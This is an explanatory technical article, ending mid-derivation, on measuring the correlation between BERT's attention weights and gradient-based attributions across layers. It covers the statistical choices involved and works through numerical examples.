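# Correlation between attention weights and gradient-based attribution across the layers of BERT

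## Attention weights, gradients and what it means to compare them

BERT is a neural network that turns a piece of text into vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google trained it on books and English Wikipedia (*BERT*, 2018). Users fine-tune it for a specific task, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, by adding an output layer and training it a little further. BERT is a stack of layers, each of which computes attention weights. These are shares between 0 and 1 that set how much each position in the text contributes to each other position. People often read them as a record of which words the model used. Gradients provide a second set of scores, which measure how strongly some output of the model responds to a small change in each word's vector. Researchers check whether the two sets of scores agree by computing the correlation between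 them at each layer.

A fine-tuned BERT might correctly label the sentence "The film was not good." as negative for different reasons. Ideally, it would use "not" and "good" together, since "good" alone suggests a positive label. But it might react only to "not", or rely on an accident of its training data, such as harsher reviewers preferring "film" to "movie". The label is the same in every case, so it doesn't show which words the model used. Attention and gradients each give every token a score that might show this. Understanding why the scores can differ requires knowing how BERT processes the sentence.

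### From tokens to a prediction

BERT splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. It adds a special token, [CLS], at the start and another, [SEP], at the end. If the input has two sentences, it also puts a [SEP] between them. The example becomes eight tokens: [CLS], "the", "film", "was", "not", "good", the full stop and [SEP]. Each token's input embedding is the sum of three learned vectors, which encode the token itself, its position and the sentence it belongs to. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, the embedding has 768 numbers.

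The embeddings then pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. (BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads.) The design of the layers comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A head multiplies every vector that enters the layer by three learned matrices, and so gets a query, a key and a value for each position, each of 64 numbers. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of that position's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$, and turns the results into shares with the softmax function:

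$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad d = 64$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. For three positions with scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The exponential keeps every weight above zero, and the division makes the weights of one position sum to 1. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ scales down the dot products, which tend to be large for long vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large values would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

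The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Each position in BERT can attend to words on its right as well as its left, so each head produces a full table of weights, eight by eight for this sentence. The 144 heads together produce 9,216 attention weights for five words and a full stop. Getting one score per token requires selecting and combining these weights. A common choice is to keep only the row of attention weights from [CLS], then take the mean or maximum over the heads.

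BERT joins the outputs of the 12 attention heads end to end, back into a vector of 768 numbers, and multiplies it by another learned matrix. A residual connection then adds the vector that stood at that position before attention. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the resulting 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales and shifts each number by learned amounts. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) divides the attention block into these parts and notes that analysts typically measure one position's contribution to another by the attention weight alone. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and reduces the vector to 768 numbers again. Another residual connection and layer normalization follow.

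Each layer outputs a hidden embedding at every position, which the next layer takes as input. After layer 12, the classifier uses only the hidden embedding of [CLS].

After layer 1, the vector at the position of "good" can already hold content from "not", "film" and every other token. This information mixing continues in each further layer, so a weight of 0.4 from [CLS] to the position of "good" in layer 5 is a weight on a blend, in which the word "good" may or may not dominate. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lists a series of papers that ignore this mixing and describe attention as if it were between words.

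### Gradients, and four ways to turn them into scores

Suppose we raise one of the 768 numbers in the input embedding of "good" by 0.001, run the model again, and see the score for "negative" fall by 0.002. The ratio, −2, is the derivative of the score with respect to that number. The 768 derivatives for "good" form its gradient. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all tokens, without changing the numbers one at a time.

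A gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the actual input, where a straight line is a fair approximation to it. It is also a vector, while a comparison with attention requires one number per token. The simplest remedy is to take its length, the gradient norm. Dividing by the sum of the lengths gives the gradient share:

$$g_j = \lVert \nabla_{x_j} f \rVert_2, \qquad c_j = \frac{g_j}{\sum_k g_k}$$

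Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $f$ is the chosen output. Brunner and colleagues use the gradient share in their method, Hidden Token Attribution. Like the attention weights of one position, the shares lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The output $f$ can be the final score or any vector inside the model, such as the 64 numbers that a head produces. For a head, the gradient is a table of 64 by 768 derivatives, and one takes its norm.

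A length has no sign. A large gradient norm for "good" means that the score would move a lot if the vector changed, and leaves open whether the word spoke for or against the label. Gradient times input restores the sign by taking the dot product of the gradient with the token's own vector:

$$\nabla_{x_j} f \cdot x_j$$

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, use "sensitivity" for what the gradient norm measures, which is how much the output would change if the input did, and "saliency" for what gradient times input measures, which is the effect the actual word had on the prediction. A model can be very sensitive to changes at a position even when the word there had little effect. Brunner and colleagues chose the norm because they wanted to measure how much each token contributes to a vector inside the model. They regard the dot product as the natural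 choice for determining whether a token counted for or against a decision.

Both scores fail where the model's response has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one variable: a function that rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the norm and the product are zero as well, although the input is the only thing that could have moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $b$, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input:

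$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j} f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, exactly the change in the output. In general, the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. In practice, a sum replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. With a single step and a baseline of zeros, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

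Integrated gradients, however, require someone to choose a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much this choice affects the result, using the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients credit each variable with one half when the baseline is (0, 0), but give all the credit to the second variable when it is (1, 0). Both answers are valid because each explains a different change. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead uses the vector of the [MASK] token, because a model that has learned to fill in masked words has also learned to treat [MASK] as missing information. BERT's pretraining was similar, since the model had to recover hidden words, most of which had been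 replaced with [MASK]. But [MASK] does not occur in fine-tuning, so the argument is weaker for a fine-tuned classifier than for the pretrained model Google released.

"The gradient" of a token can mean at least four different scores, and a study that finds attention correlates poorly with one of them does not show that it correlates poorly with the others.

### Three different comparisons

The choice of score is a smaller source of ambiguity than the choice of which output to differentiate and with respect to which vectors. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) separates two cases for the output of a head. Most of the wider debate about attention as explanation concerns a third case.

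| Comparison | Output | Vectors that change | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-head | One head's output at one position | The vectors entering that layer | Does the head respond most to the positions with the largest weights? |
| Input-to-head | One head's output at one position | The input embeddings of the whole model | Do the largest weights fall on the words that the head's output depends on? |
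| Input-to-prediction | The model's score for the predicted class | The input embeddings of the whole model | Do the largest weights fall on the words that the prediction depends on? |

For the input-to-prediction comparison, the gradient measure is often the norm defined above, with $f$ set to the raw score of the winning class. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which proposes a defence against tampered language models, gives this formula.

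"The correlation at layer 5" for the example sentence has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies which of the three comparisons was made. In the within-head comparison, only the arithmetic of a single head lies between the two sets of scores. In the input-to-head comparison, the gradient also runs back through layers 1 to 4, including their mixing, residual connections and feed-forward blocks. In the input-to-prediction comparison, it runs through all 12 layers and the classifier, while the attention weights of layer 5 describe only one step along the way. The gradient scores in this last case are the same for every layer, so the researcher compares one list of eight numbers with each layer's attention in turn. The correlation could be high in one comparison and low in another without contradiction.

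The within-head and input-to-head comparisons are the same in layer 1, because the vectors entering that layer are the input embeddings. They can differ only from layer 2 onward.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some agreement within a head. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, work out the gradient for a model with a single attention layer, no residual connections and no feed-forward block. With one head, the gradient of the prediction with respect to token $j$ is

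$$\nabla_{x_j} f = a_j \left[ W_V^\top w + \frac{w \cdot (v_j - o)}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_K^\top q \right]$$

where $a_j$ is the weight that [CLS] gives to token $j$, $q$ is the query of [CLS], $o$ the head's output there, $w$ the weights of the classifier, and $W_V$ and $W_K$ the matrices that produce values and keys. The attention weight multiplies the whole bracket, so a token with hardly any attention has hardly any gradient. The bracket differs between tokens only through $v_j - o$, the distance of a token's value vector from the weighted average. Where those distances are small, gradient norms are nearly proportional to attention weights. The classifier's weights $w$ also appear in the formula, and they can make a token with a large attention weight count against the prediction, which no attention weight can express. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the link between attention and gradient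 may not survive in deeper models. BERT has 11 more layers than theirs, and residual connections that carry each vector past the attention heads altogether.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Suppose attention and gradients highlight different words in "The film was not good.", and only one of them highlights "not" and "good". That highlighting is plausible because a human reader would rely on those words, but this is not a reason to prefer it. If the classifier in fact relied on "film", the highlighting is unfaithful, and its plausibility makes it more misleading.

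Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when its explanations look sensible, yet the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model works. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation cannot measure faithfulness. Measuring faithfulness requires a test on the model itself, such as an erasure test, which removes the highest-scoring words and measures how much the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and even the input, because any summary of a large network loses something and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

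Much of the appeal of comparing attention with gradients is that the comparison doesn't depend on human judgments of what makes a good explanation. Researchers still have to specify what the explanation should be faithful to. The weights of a head in layer 5 might accurately describe what that head does with the vectors it receives, but poorly explain why BERT classified a review as negative.

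## Computing the correlation for each layer

Each of the three comparisons gives every token in a sentence two scores, an attention weight $a_j$ and a gradient share $c_j$. A correlation coefficient reduces the two lists of scores to one number between −1 and 1. BERT-base produces a row of attention weights for each of its 144 heads at each position of each sentence, so a full study computes millions of correlations and averages them to get one per layer. Seemingly minor decisions about how to compute and average them can change the result a great deal.

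### The three coefficients

The Pearson correlation measures how nearly the two sets of scores lie on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)(c_j - \bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j - \bar c)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the means over the $n$ tokens. Both lists sum to 1, so both means are $1/n$. A token raises the correlation when its two scores are both above or both below the mean, and raises it more the further they are from the mean. Multiplying every score in a list by the same positive constant doesn't change the correlation.

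The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a study of how to explain a language model's hidden representations, defines it this way and mentions a separate form for data without ties. With $d_j$ as the difference between a token's two ranks, that form is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The Kendall correlation looks at pairs of tokens. If the two lists put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite order, then

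$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Researchers disagree about which correlation coefficient suits attention. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used Kendall's, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) used Spearman's, and Pascual and colleagues computed both Pearson's and Spearman's.

### From one head to one layer

The procedure of Pascual and colleagues covers every head and every position:

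1. Run a sentence through BERT and take, from one head, the row of attention weights that position $i$ gives to all $n$ positions.
2. Differentiate the same head's output at position $i$ with respect to the vectors entering the layer (within-head) or the input embeddings (input-to-head). Turn the gradient norms into gradient shares.
3. Correlate the two lists of $n$ numbers.
4. Repeat this for every position in every sentence, and average the correlations into one number for the head.
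5. Do the same for the other heads, and summarize the 12 numbers of each layer by their median and spread.

The input-to-prediction comparison is smaller, since it typically needs only the row of [CLS] and one list of gradient scores for the whole model.

Pascual and colleagues ran the pretrained BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 1,800 examples from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Each head's number is an average of 63,456 correlations, one per token in the examples, so each comparison requires about 9.1 million correlations for the whole model. Step 2 takes most of the computing time because a backward pass yields the gradient of a single number, and a head's output at one position has 64 numbers. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) computed similar gradients between the hidden embeddings of successive layers. This took about two hours for 256 sentences, while all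 their attention-based scores took five seconds.

The median keeps one or two outlying heads from dominating the layer's summary, but it should be reported with the spread across heads. A median of 0.5 could come from twelve heads near 0.5, or from six heads near 0.9 and six near 0.1, in which case no head has a correlation near the median.

### A worked example

Suppose a head gives the following attention weights from one position in "the film was dull", with the gradient shares shown beside them. The last column is each token's contribution to the numerator of the Pearson correlation, $(a_j - \bar a)(c_j - \bar c)$, where both means are 0.167.

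| Token | Attention | Gradient share | Attention rank | Gradient rank | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | .06 | .10 | 4 | 4 | 0.00711 |
| the | .04 | .08 | 6 | 5 | 0.01098 |
| film | .10 | .20 | 3 | 2 | −0.00222 |
| was | .05 | .07 | 5 | 6 | 0.01128 |
| dull | .15 | .37 | 2 | 1 | −0.00339 |
| [SEP] | .60 | .18 | 1 | 3 | 0.00578 |

The products sum to 0.0295. The squared deviations sum to 0.2335 for attention and 0.0639 for the gradient shares, so

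$$r = \frac{0.0295}{\sqrt{0.2335 \times 0.0639}} = 0.24$$

The absolute rank differences are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 8, so Spearman's correlation is $1 - 48/210 = 0.77$. Attention and gradients rank three of the 15 token pairs in opposite orders: [SEP] and "dull", [SEP] and "film", and "the" and "was". Kendall's correlation is therefore $(12 - 3)/15 = 0.60$.

Now leave out [SEP]. The means of the remaining five tokens are 0.08 and 0.164, and Pearson becomes

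$$r = \frac{0.0226}{\sqrt{0.0082 \times 0.0637}} = 0.99$$

Only "the" and "was" are still in opposite order, so Spearman rises to $1 - 12/120 = 0.90$ and Kendall to $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.80$.

The rise in Pearson correlation from 0.24 to 0.99 comes entirely from removing [SEP]. This token has an attention weight of 0.60 and accounts for 80% of the squared deviations in attention, but its gradient share is close to the mean, so it increases the denominator of the correlation and adds little to the numerator. Removing any other single token leaves the correlation between 0.15 and 0.58.

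[SEP] can also create agreement. If the attention weights stay the same but the gradient shares become .10, .11, .06, .10, .03 and .60, [SEP] dominates both lists, while the other tokens' gradient shares tend to fall as their attention weights rise. Pearson is then 0.95 with [SEP] and −0.99 without it. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) warns in general that outliers can seriously bias Pearson correlations. Such outliers are routine in BERT because many heads put most of their attention on [SEP] and [CLS].

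### Which tokens to include

Leaving out the special tokens makes sense when the question is which words mattered, but they belong in a study of the head itself, which gave .60 of its weight to [SEP] in the example. In *Is attention explanation?*, a thesis on recommender systems built like BERT, Baumhauer (2021) dropped the weight on the special item that marks the place of the prediction, because the comparison concerned only the user's past items. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 changes none of the three coefficients, because they do not depend on scale. Since including the special tokens can change the correlation as much as it does in the example, a study should report it both with and without them.

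The diagonal, the weight a position gives to itself, raises a similar problem. Because of the residual connections, a hidden embedding may depend strongly on its own input token even when the heads gave that position little weight. In the input-to-head comparison, the diagonal can then be an outlier in the gradient shares but not in attention. One of the variants that Modarressi and colleagues tested sets the diagonal to zero, rescales the rest of the row, and then fills the diagonal with an estimate of the residual connection's share. There is less reason to adjust the diagonal in the within-head comparison, because no residual connection lies between the vectors that enter a head and the head's output.

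Padding tokens should always be removed before computing the correlation. Software that processes several sentences at once adds these empty tokens to the shorter sentences, and they get essentially no attention and no gradient. In the example, adding six of them, with zeros in both lists, would raise the Pearson correlation from 0.24 to 0.52.

BERT also splits rarer words, so "unwatchable" might become three pieces. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) compared attribution methods with one another and scored each piece separately. This matches what the model processes, but readers think in whole words. Merging the pieces requires a rule for each list of scores. Attention weights are shares, so adding them makes sense. Gradients can be merged in several ways. If the gradient for each of the three pieces has a norm of 1, the mean of the norms is 1, their sum is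 3, and the norm of the three gradients joined end to end is 1.73. Sums favour long words in both lists, which can raise the correlation for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### What to average, and when

Step 4 computes a correlation for each head, then averages the correlations. Many studies instead average the attention weights of all heads in a layer and correlate the result once. Abnar and Zuidema did this for simplicity, and Modarressi and colleagues did it for their attention-based scores. The two orders can give very different numbers. Take three words, "film", "was" and "dull", with gradient shares of .30, .20 and .50. One head gives them weights of .10, .10 and .80, and another gives .70, .20 and .10. The heads' Pearson correlations with the gradient shares are 0.94 and −0.34, with a mean of 0.30. Averaging the heads first gives weights of .40, .15 and .45, and a Pearson correlation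 of 0.85.

Neither order is wrong in general. BERT uses its heads together, so an average over heads may describe a layer better than any single head, although a plain average ignores that some heads add larger vectors than others. Averaging also hides disagreement between heads. *Learning to Explain* (2026), which trains a small network to predict token importance from BERT's attention, keeps the 12 heads of the last layer separate because averaging them may discard useful information. The choice of order hardly comes up in the within-head and input-to-head comparisons, because each head has its own output and gradients.

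Pooling, a more dangerous shortcut, puts the tokens of all sentences into one list and computes a single correlation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, faced the same choice when comparing automatic scores for summaries with human ones, and computed a correlation for each input text before averaging. Pooling is also misleading here because attention weights and gradient shares each sum to 1 within a sentence, so tokens in short sentences have higher scores on average in both lists. For example, a 4-token sentence with attention weights of .35, .35, .15 and .15 and gradient shares of .35, .15, .35 and .15 has a correlation of zero. If we add a 20-token sentence whose scores are all .07 or .03, also with zero correlation, the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.74, entirely because the sentences differ in length.

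Averages over positions also depend on length, though less strongly. If every row counts equally, a sentence with 64 tokens has more than ten times the influence of one with 6. Averaging within each sentence first gives all sentences the same weight.

### Signs, ties and flat attention

Attention weights have no sign, so they can at best match the size of a word's effect. If they are compared with a signed score such as gradient times input, the word that most opposes the prediction ranks last, even if its effect was large. In the worked example, changing the score of "film" from .20 to −.20 lowers Spearman from 0.77 to 0.54. Most studies therefore discard the sign. Jain and Wallace took absolute gradients, and Baumhauer took absolute values of a signed measure for the reason above. Modarressi and colleagues multiplied gradient and input element by element and took the length of the resulting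 vector. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also ranks features by absolute score, and uses a separate measure for whether two explanations agree on sign.

Jain and Wallace, who studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, held the attention weights fixed while they computed gradients, so their gradients leave out any effect that a word has by changing those weights. Doing the same in BERT's within-head comparison would guarantee perfect agreement. A head's output is $\sum_j a_j v_j$, and with the weights fixed, its derivative with respect to the vector at position $j$ is $a_j$ times the same matrix for every token. The gradient shares would then equal the attention weights exactly, so a within-head correlation is informative only if the gradient also runs through the softmax.

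Exact ties are rare among attention weights unless someone has rounded them or stored them at low precision. Tied tokens get the average of the ranks they occupy, and Spearman then requires the general formula. For Kendall, a common correction called tau-b replaces the denominator with

$$\sqrt{(N - T_a)(N - T_c)}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $T_a$ and $T_c$ count the pairs tied in each list. Near-ties cause more trouble, because a tiny difference in score becomes a full rank. In a study of image models, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found Spearman slightly less stable than Pearson for this reason, when both started from ranks averaged over many images.

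Pearson correlation is unstable when attention is nearly uniform, because the formula divides by the spread of the weights and so magnifies small differences. Suppose a head gives the example's six tokens weights of .166, .166, .167, .166, .168 and .167. The Pearson correlation with the gradient shares is 0.98. Moving .002 of attention from "dull" to [CLS] changes the correlation to −0.19, although the head's output would barely change. The rank correlations are no more stable here. If the weights are exactly equal, all three coefficients are undefined, and the average then depends on whether the researcher drops such rows or counts them as zero.

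Attention is closer to uniform in some layers than in others. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer and found that raw attention was almost uniform above layer three in the examples they inspected. A low average correlation in such a layer could mean that attention favors different tokens than the gradient-based attribution does, or that it hardly favors any tokens at all. Reporting the spread of the attention weights alongside the correlation would help readers tell these two cases apart.

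Correlations are noisier for short sentences. Randomly shuffling the attention weights of a sentence with $n$ tokens gives Pearson and Spearman correlations that average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 0.45 for 6 tokens and 0.17 for 34, the median length in the study by Pascual and colleagues. They excluded examples with more than 64 tokens because beyond that length different attention weights can produce exactly the same head output.

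The share of sentences with a statistically significant correlation is a poor summary because a correlation of the same strength is easier to detect in a longer text. Jain and Wallace report this share for two sets of film reviews, one averaging 19 words per review and the other 179. Among negative reviews, the mean Kendall correlation between attention and gradients was 0.40 in the shorter set and 0.37 in the longer one, but the correlation was significant in 59% of the short reviews and all of the long ones.

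### Baselines

A correlation of 0.4 is hard to interpret without a baseline that ignores the content of the sentence. The simplest baseline shuffles the attention weights within each row and recomputes the correlation. For the six-token example, 37 of the 720 possible orders give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.77, so that value from a single sentence is weak evidence. Over hundreds of sentences, the average shuffled correlation is close to zero, and almost any real pattern will exceed it.

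A harder baseline scores each token by its closeness to position $i$ and correlates that score with the gradient shares, since attention and gradients could agree merely because both favour nearby tokens. Pascual and colleagues found that the tokens around a position tend to contribute most to a head's output there, even when the head's attention pattern looks different. If the row in the worked example belongs to [CLS], the baseline's Spearman correlation is −0.37, so closeness does not explain the 0.77. A stricter version uses the head's average attention at each distance, which Pascual and colleagues computed for other purposes. Attention must correlate with the gradient shares more strongly than this average does to show that it tracks the particular sentence. A third variant uses the attention row from another sentence of the same length, which also preserves the head's preference for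 [CLS] and [SEP].

Computing the same correlation for an untrained BERT, with the same architecture and random weights, shows how much agreement comes from the arithmetic alone. This comparison matters most within a head, where the attention weight multiplies the gradient. If the untrained model's correlation were as high as the trained model's, it would still correctly describe how heads work, but it would not be evidence of anything BERT learned about language.

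These baselines give a lower reference point for the correlation. Jain and Wallace also looked for an upper one by correlating gradients with the change in the prediction after removing each word. These two measures correlated with each other more strongly than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Arbitrary ordering among unimportant words should lower all of these correlations similarly, so this noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

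Knowing whether the model needs its attention weights also helps in interpreting the correlation. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, replaced the weights in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with uniform ones. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 78% to 60%, but on long film reviews it fell only from 89% to 88%. A weak correlation on the film reviews is less informative about attention as an explanation, since the model can do that task almost as well with uniform weights.

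### Averages and intervals

Averaging correlations introduces a small bias. The sampling distribution of a correlation is skewed, because values near 1 have little room above them, and the plain average tends to come out too close to zero. The usual remedy is the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1:

$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r}, \qquad r = \frac{e^{2z} - 1}{e^{2z} + 1}$$

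One transforms each correlation with the first formula, averages the results, and converts the average back with the second. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* describes this as the standard approach. Another advantage is that the variance of $z$ is about $1/(n-3)$ whatever the correlation, as *Do methods matter in the meta-analysis of partial correlation coefficients?* (2026) explains. This suggests weighting each sentence by $n-3$, where $n$ is its number of tokens, so a sentence with 64 tokens would have a weight of 61 and one with 6 tokens would have a weight of 3.

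Statisticians disagree about whether the transformation reduces the bias. Strube, in *Averaging Correlation Coefficients*, cites earlier work which found that the Fisher average overestimates the correlation by less than the plain average underestimates it. *Synthesizing Correlations with Computational Likelihood Approach* (2017) states that the upward bias is usually larger and the downward bias negligible. The dispute matters little for attention studies. With normally distributed data and one true correlation $\rho$, a plain average of many correlations underestimates $\rho$ by roughly $\rho(1-\rho^2)/2n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and the Fisher average overestimates it by almost the same amount. This fits Strube's own finding that the two biases become similar in size as the number of correlations grows. For $\rho = 0.5$, the bias is about 0.02 with 8 tokens and 0.006 with 34.

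The two averages differ more when the correlations truly vary, as they do across heads and sentences. The plain average of 0.20 and 0.98 is 0.59, while the Fisher average is 0.85, because the transformation gives extreme values more influence. *Fisher transformation based Confidence Intervals of Correlations in Fixed- and Random-Effects Meta-Analysis* (2020) reviews simulations of such cases, which do not identify a single best method. The Fisher average can also fail for rank correlations on short sentences, because two rankings of five tokens match perfectly by chance once in 120 times, and a correlation of exactly 1 has an infinite $z$. The plain average that Pascual and colleagues used is therefore a reasonable default, provided that researchers state that they used it. Deutsch and colleagues point out that an average of correlations is not strictly a correlation, so it is best read as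 the typical agreement within a sentence.

The Fisher transformation also gives a confidence interval for a single correlation, found by computing $z \pm 1.96\, c/\sqrt{n-b}$ and converting both ends back to correlations. Deutsch and colleagues give the constants as $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ for Pearson, $b = 3$ and $c = \sqrt{1 + r^2/2}$ for Spearman, and $b = 4$ and $c = \sqrt{0.437}$ for Kendall. For the Pearson correlation of 0.24 in the six-token example, the 95% interval runs from −0.71 to 0.88. This interval is only a rough guide because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, and attention weights are far from normal. The formula also treats the tokens as a random sample, although they are the whole sentence.

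A study can properly treat its set of sentences as a sample, and the bootstrap builds an interval directly from them. From 1,800 sentences, one draws 1,800 at random with replacement, recomputes every head's average and the layer's median, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. It is important to draw whole sentences rather than individual rows, because rows from the same example tend to resemble each other. The study by Pascual and colleagues has 63,456 rows per head from 1,800 examples, and treating those rows as independent could make the interval up to six times too narrow.

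Abnar and Zuidema report the mean Spearman correlation between raw attention and input gradients for 100 sentences and a fine-tuned DistilBERT. It was 0.12 in layer 1, 0.09 in layer 3, 0.08 in layer 5 and 0.09 in layer 6, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Each mean therefore has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.04, which is too wide to conclude that agreement declines with depth. A paired test would be more sensitive, because every layer processes the same sentences. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test for such comparisons. For each sentence, the test swaps the two layers' correlations with probability one half, and it counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

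All of this holds the model fixed. Fine-tuning BERT again with a different random seed gives different weights and may give different correlations, which is why Neely and colleagues averaged over three training runs and Jukić and colleagues over five. Deutsch and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring a similar source of variation, the choice of summarization systems. When they resampled only the input texts, their 95% intervals contained the correlation found on new texts and systems 62% to 73% of the time. When they resampled both texts and systems, this rose to between 88% and 93%. Bootstrapping sentences with one fine-tuned BERT therefore gives an interval for that model, and extending the result to BERT fine-tuned on the task in general requires several training runs.

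## The view that attention is accurate within a layer but not about input words

Pascual and colleagues argue that attention weights accurately describe what a head does with the vectors it receives, but are misleading about which input words the head's output depends on. If [CLS] gives a weight of 0.4 to the position of "good" in layer 5, the vector at that position has a 40% share in the head's weighted average. But the four earlier layers have mixed information from other words into that vector, so the word "good" itself may have a much smaller share.

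They argue that attention is accurate within a layer because a head only averages value vectors, so its weights are how much of each vector goes into the result. To test whether attention is also accurate about input words, they applied Hidden Token Attribution, the gradient-share method of Brunner and colleagues, to each head separately.

### The correlations

Pascual and colleagues averaged the correlations for each head of the pretrained BERT-base over their 1,800 MNLI examples, with these results:

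| | Within-head | Input-to-head |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Above 0.7 in all heads but two; above 0.85 in 90% of heads | Below 0.5 in most heads after four layers; median below 0.25 in the last four layers |
| Spearman | At least 0.9 in all heads but four; above 0.95 in 75% of heads | Median below 0.7 by layer 3 and below 0.25 in layer 12 |

The two comparisons are identical in layer 1, so the input-to-head correlations start high, then fall in later layers. By the last layers, a head's attention weights reveal little about which input tokens affect its output.

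A second analysis looked at positions instead of individual sentences. Heads gave more attention to positions on the left of the current one in the early layers, and more to positions on the right in later layers. German and Arabic versions of BERT had the same pattern. The gradient shares of the input tokens were much more balanced, especially after layer 4. Pascual and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the early heads mix content from the left into the hidden embeddings, so a later head that attends to the right also picks up some content from the left.

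They also infer from the attention pattern that BERT processes language from left to right, as people do. This is hard to reconcile with their own distinction between hidden embeddings and input words, since the shift in attention concerns hidden embeddings. By their gradient measure, the later heads draw about equally on words from both sides.

### Why attention and gradients agree within a head

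Most of the within-head correlation follows from the formula for a head's output. Let $e_j$ be the vector that enters the layer at position $j$. Its value vector is $v_j = W_V e_j$ and its key is $k_j = W_K e_j$, omitting constant biases, which drop out of the derivatives used here. When $j \neq i$, a small change in $e_j$ affects the head's output at position $i$, $o_i = \sum_m a_{im} v_m$, in two ways.

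The head's output at position $i$ depends on the input at position $j$ partly through the value vector $v_j$. If $v_j$ changes, the output changes by $a_{ij}$ times that amount, which contributes $a_{ij} W_V$ to the derivative.

The other is through the key, which enters the score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$. Raising this score increases the weight on position $j$ and lowers all the other weights. With $\delta_{mj}$ equal to 1 when $m = j$ and 0 otherwise, the derivative of the softmax is

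$$\frac{\partial a_{im}}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{im}(\delta_{mj} - a_{ij})$$

Multiplying by the value vectors and summing over $m$ gives the effect on the output:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij} v_j - a_{ij} \sum_m a_{im} v_m = a_{ij}(v_j - o_i)$$

So the output moves towards $v_j$, at a rate proportional to the attention weight. The score itself changes with $e_j$ at the rate $W_K^\top q_i / \sqrt{d}$. Adding the two effects gives the full derivative:

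$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial e_j} = a_{ij} \left[ W_V + \frac{(v_j - o_i)(W_K^\top q_i)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} \right], \qquad j \neq i$$

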